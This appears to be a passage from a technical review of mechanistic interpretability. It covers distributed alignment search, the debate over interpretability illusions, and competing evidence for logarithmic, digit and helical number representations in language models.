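A variable rarely has its own neurons in a network. Suppose one neuron holds $s + c$, another holds $s - c$, and the output copies the first. The neurons are (9, 1) in the base run, where $s = 5$ and $c = 4$, and (12, 2) in the source run, where $s = 7$. Changing only $s$ in the base run to its source value should therefore give an output of $7 + 4 = 11$. Swapping the first neuron gives 12 and swapping the second gives 9, so neither seems to hold $s$. But the average of the two neurons is $s$. Changing that average from 5 to 7 while keeping their difference the same gives (11, 3), and the output is 11.

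Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Emneby and colleagues used on birth years, can find such combinations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. In its general form, it learns a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular and of length one, and swaps only the part of the activation in the subspace they span:

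$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top\big(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the output after each swap match the algorithm's. The researcher chooses the subspace's size $k$ in advance, although a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it along with $R$.

An early success involved a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects share the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that no groups of individual neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but that rotating the activations of a hidden layer was enough to reveal them.

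### From an algorithm's variable to a representation

Geiger and colleagues argue that this relation also lets us say what a state represents. For example, a child might see two shapes and two faces and have to say whether both pairs match or both differ. In the algorithm for this task, one variable is 1 if the faces have the same expression and 0 otherwise. If a state in the child's brain, or in a network, plays this variable's causal role, it represents whether the expressions match, because it carries that information and later steps use it.

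The argument depends on the inputs and outputs already having content. It can explain how a state between them comes to represent whether two facial expressions are the same, but not how the inputs come to represent faces. For a language model, it therefore doesn't settle whether a "date" variable represents when events happen or the words people use for them.

Harding's criteria also require that a state be able to misrepresent. Suppose a network matches the algorithm except on one pair of faces with different expressions, which puts it in the state it normally enters for identical expressions, so it gives the wrong answer. The network seems to misrepresent those faces as matching. However, another algorithm that treats this pair as an exception would fit the network perfectly, and its variable would have the correct value.

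We can therefore say that the network misrepresents something only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may predict new behaviour better, or that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error to correct. These are sensible reasons, but they don't come from interchange accuracy, which is always higher for the algorithm that includes the wrong answer as an exception. Training may provide another reason, because a network whose training penalised that answer has failed at its task, whatever algorithm describes it.

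### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

DAS selects any direction that gives the right output when swapped, whether or not the network normally uses it. In the two-neuron example, the output copies the total from the first neuron and doesn't use the second. The swap still gives 11, as if a later step had added $c$ to $s$.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a starker example. A network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would change the output if it were not. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lies halfway between these two. If we swap the component along this direction from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, the hidden values change from $(1, 0,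 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. A successful swap of $x$ would give the same output, but the third value, which normally carries $x$ to the output, hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model read unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream. They then swapped the value along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed.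 A value above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

| Part swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a disconnected component, meaning one that cannot affect the output by itself. Swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden dimensions but writes to a residual stream with only 768, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. For the residual stream, "disconnected" instead means that three important attention heads do not read the component.

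### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good distributed representation will often include some of those directions. They also argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would reject even the third hidden value in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries $x$. They calculate that, after the removal, swapping the value from $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

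This calculation depends on the vector's length. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, and Wu and colleagues use it at that length. Restoring it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do when they patch along the subspace it spans, makes the output 5 again. But the output is also 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So the test cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction there is artificial, since rotating the hidden values would exchange the two directions' roles.

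The dispute about GPT-2 is more substantial. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. In their own study of a larger model, Alpaca, accuracy was around 85% even on prompts unlike the training data. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

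Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may mean no more than "give the source's answer" and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The whole-activation swap is still the best evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view. Finding a direction that changes the output shows what the network can do. But if replacing the MLP's entire activation does not change the answer in the same way, the MLP is not passing on the names' order in normal runs.

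Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make this comparison general. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the sensitivity of the output to each dimension. For small changes, the effect of the whole swap splits into two:

$$w^\top \Delta = w^\top RR^\top \Delta + w^\top (I - RR^\top)\Delta$$

A learned part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If the effects in the MLP added up, the rest would contribute about −55%.

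DAS tends to find such parts because its usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used it on a small Qwen model judging a film review, a single direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, training DAS to match the network's own effect instead removed most of the excess. A score above that of the whole-activation swap is therefore not stronger evidence for the learned subspace. The comparison is fair only if the two inputs differ just in the variable being tested. In the addition example, swapping everything would also replace $c$ and give 12.

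### Any algorithm in any network

DAS only rotates activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the alignment map $\phi$ can be any invertible function. The analyst computes $z = \phi(h)$ for the base and source runs, replaces the numbers in the base's $z$ that stand for the variable with those from the source, and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.

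They prove that some map of this kind will match any algorithm for a task to any network, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no information about the input is lost
- in every layer, some activation would produce each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
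- the network gives the right answers on the task

The addition example shows roughly why. Suppose a network computes $b + c$ first and never computes $a + b$. Its activations still identify the input, so $\phi$ can work out $a$, $b$ and $c$ and store $a + b$ in one place. After a swap, that place holds 7 while the rest still describes the base input. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 11. $\phi^{-1}$ can turn the swapped representation into any such activation, so the map has done the addition.

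Sutter and colleagues tested this with maps built from invertible neural networks. The maps reached over 80% accuracy on small networks with random weights when the task was comparing two pairs, which has only two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, yet the maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. The untrained models could not do the task, so they did not satisfy even the last assumption.

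For the model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly along with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear map had found the real mechanism, but say they cannot justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task themselves.

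With no limit on $\phi$, the analyst can always find an activation that produces the required output. This is the causal version of Newman's problem, that some mapping always exists. Interventions were supposed to prevent it, because an analyst can invent a relation but not the network's response to a change. They don't prevent it here because the analyst also designs the change.

The causal result requires more than Newman's, which needs only the right number of items. It also shows that a matching map exists without showing that an analyst can find it. When Sutter and colleagues tried to match the pair-comparison network to an algorithm that stores the first object unchanged, even their non-linear maps stayed at about 50%.

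Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that it takes little for a network to implement an algorithm. We can still use a map contrived to fit the algorithm to control the network, so they count it as a genuine implementation, though not necessarily a good explanation. This keeps the definition simple, but we learn very little from the claim that a network implements an algorithm until we know which maps the analyst allowed.

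### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the theorem, because a rotation cannot compute $a + b$ from activations that merely identify the input in some arbitrary way. The restriction assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces. Each transformer layer reads the residual stream through linear maps, which makes the assumption reasonable but does not prove it. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. But the assumption can fail, since they cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and the symbol's identity in the vector's direction.

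The test also assumes that each variable has its own part of the activation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that this may not be true of real networks. Linearity does not prevent dormant pathways, since the examples from Makelov and colleagues use a single direction.

### New inputs and untrained networks

Researchers can require the map to work on new inputs without assuming anything about how the network stores information, but they must decide which inputs belong to the same task. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on unseen sentences but failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. A random split of the data would have missed this failure, just as it can miss that a probe has memorised countries.

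Geiger and colleagues give the most weight to generalisation. If someone really compares two pairs by the proposed algorithm, replacing the faces with arrows should change how they judge one of the pairs and leave the rest of the algorithm the same. But generalisation does not rule out a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues got the 46.7% effect when they tested their MLP direction on different names, objects and sentence templates.

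Comparing the result with one from an untrained network also requires no assumption about encoding, as long as the analyst fits the same kind of map to both networks. This comparison would have shown immediately that the perfect scores on Pythia were misleading. It also counts against the MLP direction, because Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

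The difference between the two scores is harder to interpret. In the two smallest Pythia models, the maps did worse after training than before, possibly because training made information about the input harder to extract. A trained network could therefore use a variable and still score no higher than an untrained one.

### Keeping activations natural

A swap can produce an activation that no input would produce. In the toy network from Makelov and colleagues, natural activations always have the form $(x, 0, x)$, so (3, 2, 1) is abnormal. In GPT-2, swapping along the MLP direction pushed the MLP's output well outside its usual range. Checking for abnormal activations would have caught both cases.

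However, legitimate swaps can fail the same check. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how DAS sets aside part of the activation for activity that does not affect behaviour. In the addition example, that part might still record the base's $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ after the swap has set $s$ to 7. No input produces this combination, but it is harmless if later layers don't use the old values.

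The analyst therefore has to decide which departures from normal activations matter, and this requires assuming in advance which differences affect later layers. Swapping the whole activation avoids this problem at a single layer and position, because every value there comes from a real run, but it cannot isolate one variable.

In the network with two neurons, the swap is linear, works for every input, and produces (11, 3), exactly what the network would produce for 3 + 4 + 4. Yet these checks miss that the output only copies a total that was already there. To show that the network computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$, the researcher would have to intervene before the total appears and find the component that reads $s$, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the attention heads that compare line lengths.

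## Choosing between rival structures for number

The addition example in the last section assumed a particular form for stored numbers. In real language models, researchers have reported at least three: a line that places numbers by the logarithm of their size, a separate code for each digit, and a set of waves. They decoded all three from models of similar size, some of them closely related. A good decoding score therefore doesn't show which one a model uses.

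### The number 37 in three codes

A logarithmic line represents a number's logarithm along one direction. In base 2, 37 is at about 5.21. Doubling a number always moves it the same distance, so 10 and 20 are about six times as far apart as 80 and 90.

A digit code represents each digit of a number separately. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) proposed one circle per digit position, with digit $t$ at the point $(\cos 2\pi t/10,\; \sin 2\pi t/10)$.

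Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a straight line combined with several circles of different periods:

$$B(n) = \Big[\,n,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\; \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A line and one circle together trace a coil, hence the name "generalised helix". Each coordinate except the first is a wave that repeats every $T$ numbers.

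| Code | What it holds for 37 |
| --- | --- |
| Logarithmic line | 5.21 |
| Digits | tens digit at 108°, units digit at 252° |
| Helix | 37 on the line, and 180°, 144°, 252° and 133.2° on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 |

The helix's circle of period 10 is identical to the circle for the units digit. The helix and the digit code differ in how they represent tens. From 39 to 40, the circle for the tens digit turns by 36°, while the helix's circle of period 100 turns by 3.6°.

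### The mistakes each code predicts

Suppose noise shifts a number along the logarithmic line by the equivalent of 2%. Then 37 becomes 36 or 38, and 833 becomes roughly 816 or 850. Answers off by 10 should be no more common than answers off by 9 or 11.

In a digit code, an error of one in a single digit turns 37 into 27, 47, 36 or 38. The hundreds digit of a larger number is as easy to misread as the units digit, so large errors can be as common as small ones.

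For the helix, suppose later layers score each candidate answer $m$ by how well its angles match those of the true number $n$:

$$s(m) = \sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi(m-n)}{T}$$

If $n$ is 37, the right answer scores 4. The candidates 27 and 47 match on three circles and almost match on the fourth, so they score 3.81, while 36 and 38 score only 1.12. A little noise will therefore tend to produce answers off by ten.

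Errors of exactly 10 or 100 are evidence against a line but do not distinguish a digit code from a helix. An error of 9 would be more informative. Since 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle, a last digit of 9 could be misread as 0. In a digit code, this would turn 39 into 30, but in a helix it should give 40, because the other components would still indicate a number near 39.

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar pattern in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

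These mistakes might come from how the model chooses its answer rather than how it stores the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that GPT-J was failing to carry a ten. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they found no significant difference. They found that GPT-J's scores for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10 and are skewed towards smaller numbers, which would explain both kinds of error. The mistakes are therefore more direct evidence of how the model chooses an answer than of how it stores 37.

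### Decoded magnitudes and spoken comparisons

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, looked for a logarithmic line in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used questions that mix two notations, such as "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?", and fitted a linear probe for the logarithm of each number. In Mistral-7B, the probe on the best layer reached an $R^2$ above 0.998 on held-out questions, with a median error of 2.3%. On numbers in arXiv papers, $R^2$ fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%.

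The near-perfect score is partly due to the narrow set of prompts. A probe fitted only to ordinary numerals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe fitted only to scientific notation scored 0.34 on ordinary numerals. A single probe fitted to both can add together a separate direction for each notation, just as a map probe could combine separate directions for lakes and cities. Poor transfer doesn't prove that the model has two lines, because training data this uniform leave a probe's direction poorly determined.

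Yuchi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the question's last token to identify the larger number, and compared it with the models' own answers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Classifier on activations | Model's own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% |
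| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% |

Whether the models "know" the answers depends on what the classifier contributed. If the last token holds the two logarithms along separate directions, a linear classifier can compare them itself by subtracting one from the other. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against the classifier doing this. The magnitudes they decoded from the numerals were too noisy to rank numbers within about 15% of each other, yet in four of the seven models the classifier did much better on close pairs, so those models had probably already compared the numbers.

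The two columns also come from different tests. The classifier learned from many labelled questions, while the models were given one worked example before answering. Llama-2 and Mistral nearly always chose the second number, which suggests they had not inferred the task. Fine-tuning on these questions raised the seven models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%.

Adding the classifier's error to the fine-tuning objective raised the average further to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. This suggests that making the comparison easier to decode helps a model answer correctly. Adding the magnitude probe's error brought no improvement, so the fine-tuning results are not evidence that the models use a logarithmic line. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not change any activations while the models were answering.

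### A probe that fits perfectly at every layer

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) averaged activations for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 over five sentences each, then compared the distances between these averages with distances on a logarithmic line. In the upper half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers, the rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for an ordinary number line. The study also included an intervention.

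However, the 26 numbers are a poor test of the rival codes. Of the 17 that are 10 or more, only the number 15 does not end in zero, so their positions on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 hardly vary. Cacioli planned to look for waves only if the simpler models fitted badly enough, and they never did. In a separate analysis, logarithmic size explained far more of the distances than the number of digits did (55–63% against 8–15%). But that analysis tested the length of a numeral, and Levy and Geva's claim was about which digits it contains.

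To find a direction for the intervention, Cacioli fitted a ridge probe for the logarithm of the number. With 26 values in 4,096 dimensions, it reached an $R^2$ of 1.0 at every layer, just as a probe can fit 26 letters to any shape. The score therefore could neither support the direction nor show which layer to use. Cacioli relied on other checks:

- the leading principal component of the 26 averages had to have a correlation above 0.8 with the logarithm
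- pushes along the probe's direction had to do more than pushes along ten random directions
- the test covered several layers, rather than only the one that the probe's score selected

The check on the principal component is good evidence that these 26 averages differ mainly in size, because PCA doesn't use the labels. But it does little to validate the probe's direction, because many directions fit the 26 logarithms perfectly, and their predictions all have the same correlation with the leading component. Steering along the component itself or predicting numbers left out of the fit would have been a stronger test. Cacioli acknowledges that the data do not determine a unique direction.

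The intervention used 200 questions that compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Cacioli pushed activations along the direction at four strengths and measured how the probability of the answer changed.

| Model and layer | Average change | Compared with random directions | With stronger pushes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times | changes steadily |
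| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 | 1.22 times | flat |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times | changes steadily |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times | flat |

Layers 23 and 22 are where the distances best matched a logarithmic line. (Elsewhere the paper gives the change at Llama's layer 23 as 0.011, against 0.009 for random directions.)

The result at layer 5 suggests that later layers respond to something related to size, but the effect is under three percentage points, and Cacioli ran this test only after the planned one failed. The planned test used ordinary numerals, which the models compared almost perfectly, so there was little room for an effect. The weak results in later layers don't show that the models don't use size there, since they may use it in a way that a push along one direction doesn't affect.

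### Weber's law in animals and in models

Weber's law is the finding that the smallest difference an animal can detect between two quantities grows in proportion to the quantities. An animal that can just tell 10 dots from 12 can just tell 50 from 60. A logarithmic line with equal noise everywhere predicts this. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of correctly judging $a$ to be larger than $b$ is

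$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(a/b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ordinary number line also predicts it if the noise grows with the number, with standard deviation $kn$:

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-b}{k\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right)$$

Both formulas depend only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. With $\sigma$ and $k$ at 0.1, both give 71% for 40 against 37 and for 400 against 370. Behaviour alone may therefore not be enough to tell the two apart, as happened in *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, a study of rats.

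Recordings from neurons can help. In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, Dehaene argued that recordings from number-tuned neurons in monkeys had settled the question in favour of a logarithmic line. Other recordings are less clear. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, firing rates followed the number and its logarithm about equally well. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, neurons distinguished numbers more evenly on a logarithmic scale than on three other scales.

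The evidence from animals is stronger than a logarithmic pattern of distances in a language model, because it connects the neurons to behaviour. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes neurons in humans, monkeys and birds whose tuning gets broader for larger numbers, just as the animals' judgements get less precise. Neurons are also noisy, so similar patterns of firing are hard to tell apart. A language model's activation for a given prompt is essentially the same every time, so later layers may be able to separate two numbers however close their activations are. Logarithmic spacing alone therefore doesn't predict that the model's judgements will follow Weber's law.

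The models' behaviour matches the law poorly. Llama's accuracy on the mixed expressions rose from 75.2% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. A logarithmic line noisy enough to give 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 would give more than 99% at a ratio of 1.2, so most errors at larger ratios must have another cause, perhaps a failure to interpret the expressions. Mistral also had the logarithmic spacing, but the difference between two numbers predicted its accuracy better than their ratio did.

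Both models answered at chance when they compared durations or distances, although their activations for these quantities also had logarithmic spacing. Those questions mixed units, such as minutes and hours, so the models may have failed at conversion rather than comparison. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit but did not.

The spacing may instead come from the training text. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a whole number $n$ falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$. Neuroscientists have argued that a system with limited capacity should space common values farther apart, which leads to an approximately logarithmic scale when small numbers are the most common. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training a language model on text with a different distribution of numbers. Cacioli also included nouns as common as the numbers, and the distances between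 them followed meaning rather than frequency. But numbers of similar size also appear in similar contexts, so the word statistics discussed earlier could put them in order.

### Digits, or waves that look like digits

Levy and Geva fitted one circular probe per digit to activations for 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. For digits in most other bases, accuracy was 20% or less. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number, divided into 2,000 parts, was right less than 1% of the time. That failure is weak evidence against a coarse line, because the single-circle probe has to be accurate to within 0.09°, while a digit's probe can be off by up to 18°.

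Accurate digit probes do not rule out waves either. On a smooth circle of period 100, the numbers 30 to 39 occupy the arc from 108° to 140.4°. A linear probe can rotate the circle back by 16.2°, which centres the arc on 108°, the position of the digit 3. All ten numbers are then within 16.2° of that position, inside the 18° margin. The same rotation works for every other group of ten, so a probe could recover every tens digit from a smooth wave that contains no separate digits.

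Noise would cause different errors in the two codes. If the probe read the tens digit from a smooth wave, it would mostly misread numbers near a boundary, such as 39 and 40. If the model stored the tens digit separately, the probe would misread 35 as often as 39. Anyone with the probe's individual predictions could check this.

Levy and Geva also had Llama compare numbers that differ in one digit. It answered correctly for 94% of pairs that differed in the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A noisy line of magnitude should make 371 and 372 much harder to tell apart than 171 and 871. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it could not have compared these numerals character by character and must have learned something about the digits that each token contains.

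To test causation, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and reversed the activation along a digit's two directions in layer 3. This half turn around the circle should change the digit by 5, so that changing the tens digit turns 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens. In about half of all cases the answer was close, usually with the changed digit off by one. A similar intervention along a straight line produced the exact number less than 1% of the time.

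The circles therefore affect the number that the model repeats, but rotating them by half a turn can't show whether they represent digits. If the model encodes each digit separately, only 325 is correct. If it uses a smooth wave of period 100, 325 and 425 fit the new angle equally well, since both are 50 away from the original 375, but Levy and Geva would have counted 425 as a failure.

### Adding by rotation

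On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 37 + 25, the circle of period 10 gives $252° + 180° = 432°$, which is the same as 72°, the position of 2. The circle of period 100 gives $133.2° + 90° = 223.2°$, the position of 62. This is the correct sum, and the circle of period 10 gives its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks that did modular addition.

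They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, they traced these steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

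To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the activations. They then ran the model with a wrong number and patched in the fitted version of the right one. The patch raised the right answer's score nearly as much as patching in the real activation. It also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but not when the researchers fitted the helix to the numbers in a random order. Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. At the last token, a nine-dimensional helix for the sum worked better in some layers than the first 27 principal components.

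One step is missing. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this computation in the MLPs. They show that GPT-J starts with two helices and produces a third, but not that it gets there by rotation. The helix for the sum also had weaker effects in Llama 3.1 8B, and they suspect that this model uses other methods as well. Its periods of 2, 5 and 10 do match those that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model's month arithmetic.

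A line alone would not be precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 and got an $R^2$ of 0.997. The numbers have a standard deviation of about 29, so the fit leaves a typical error of $29\sqrt{0.003} \approx 1.6$. Adding two positions raises the typical error to about 2.2, but the sum must be within 0.5 of the right answer to round correctly. If the errors are normally distributed, that happens about 18% of the time. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added positions on the line, they got less than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so small errors don't change the digit.

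In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the model adds a difference it stored earlier. They gave it sequences of numbers whose steps up and down eventually repeat, so that the next number is the last one plus an earlier step. They transplanted activations from such a sequence into one consisting only of 100s. When the earlier step was −8, the model became more likely to answer 92, which is not the next number in either sequence.

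This is good evidence that later layers use a relation between two numbers, which Mallory and Shea both require of a structural representation. However, Chowdhury and colleagues transplanted whole activations, so the result would have been the same whether the network encoded the step as a position on a line, a digit with a sign or a set of angles.

### Steering towards the right answer

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the models' number embeddings were the same in all eight, although the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest set with perfect agreement. They then built a probe that scores each value $n$ from 0 to 999 with learned sine waves:

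$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_j a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j n)\,(W h)_j$$

$W$ is a linear map from the activation $h$ to one number per wave, and the fit also sets each wave's amplitude $a_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $f_j$. The probe was more than 90% accurate in most layers of six models, on ordinary text and on numbers absent from its training data. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text.

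A probe of this kind does not show that the model stores waves rather than digits, because sine waves can add up to any repeating pattern, and the tens digit repeats every hundred numbers. With enough waves, the probe could also approximate a logarithmic curve.

For the causal test, Štefánik and colleagues took multiplication and division problems that the models had got wrong. They constructed an activation $e_y$ that the probe would read as the right answer $y$, then moved the model's own activation towards it:

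$$h' = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\,e_y$$

Depending on the model and layer, this corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division. These figures are optimistic, because they use the strength $\alpha$ that worked best in each setting. The steering also used the right answer as an input, so it did not make the models better at calculating.

The experiment shows that later layers respond to the direction. But the researchers intervened in upper layers, where a push towards 56 could just make the token "56" more likely, as the vector for "above" may have done with spatial relations. Steering with the new probe nearly always worked better than steering with an older one, but the older probe also used waves. A useful control would be a probe that learns separate weights for every number and assumes no waves. If it corrected as many errors, the sinusoidal shape would not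 explain why the steering worked.

### Which code for which task

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated their patching experiment in GPT-J on other tasks. The table shows how much patching in each version of the right number's activation raised the right answer's score at the best layer. The principal components, the helix and the polynomial all have nine terms. The polynomial stands in for any smooth scale of magnitude, including a roughly logarithmic one.

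| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| $x - a = 0$, find $x$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |
| odd or even | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |

The smooth nine-term polynomial in the last row can't separate odd from even numbers between 0 and 99, yet it had almost the full effect. The measure tracks only the right answer's score, so a patch that raises the scores of several answers also counts as a success. Large gaps between codes are therefore more informative than the codes' individual scores.

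For addition and subtraction, the helix does much better than its rivals. Along with the ablation and the answers that are off by ten, this result makes the evidence that a model uses a particular code stronger for addition than for any other task, at least in GPT-J.

The evidence is less decisive for recall, where finding $x$ when $x - a = 0$ only requires repeating $a$. The helix does much better than the polynomial but slightly worse than the principal components, so the model probably uses something besides the helix. Levy and Geva's half-turns also support this, since they changed what Llama repeated but rarely produced exactly the intended number.

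The results for division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5 don't favour the helix over a smooth scale. This makes sense for division because the rounded answer depends mainly on the size of $a$.

The structure a model uses to compare numbers seems to depend on how the prompt presents them. With ordinary numerals, Llama's errors hardly depended on the size of the difference. This suggests that it uses digits or waves, but nobody has confirmed this by intervention. With mixed expressions such as "three dozen", a direction related to size had a small effect in early layers. Yuchi and colleagues decoded magnitudes very accurately for a third kind of comparison, but did not test whether the models used those magnitudes.

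Most of these results are compatible. An activation can contain a line and several circles at once, and the helix already includes both. Levy and Geva's digit circles may be largely the same structure as Kantamneni and Tegmark's waves. The birth-year directions described earlier are independent evidence for a general representation of size, since they could also raise other numerical answers.

The clearest disagreement is over how numbers are spaced along the line. In GPT-J, the leading principal component is nearly linear from 0 to 99, then jumps at 100, while Cacioli found logarithmic spacing from 1 to 1,000 in other models. Both patterns could exist in one model. If numbers with one, two and three digits occupied separate regions and were evenly spaced within each, the spacing would look roughly logarithmic across the whole range. Testing closely spaced numbers on both sides of 100 would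 show whether there is a jump, but Cacioli's 26 values include none between 90 and 100 or between 100 and 150.

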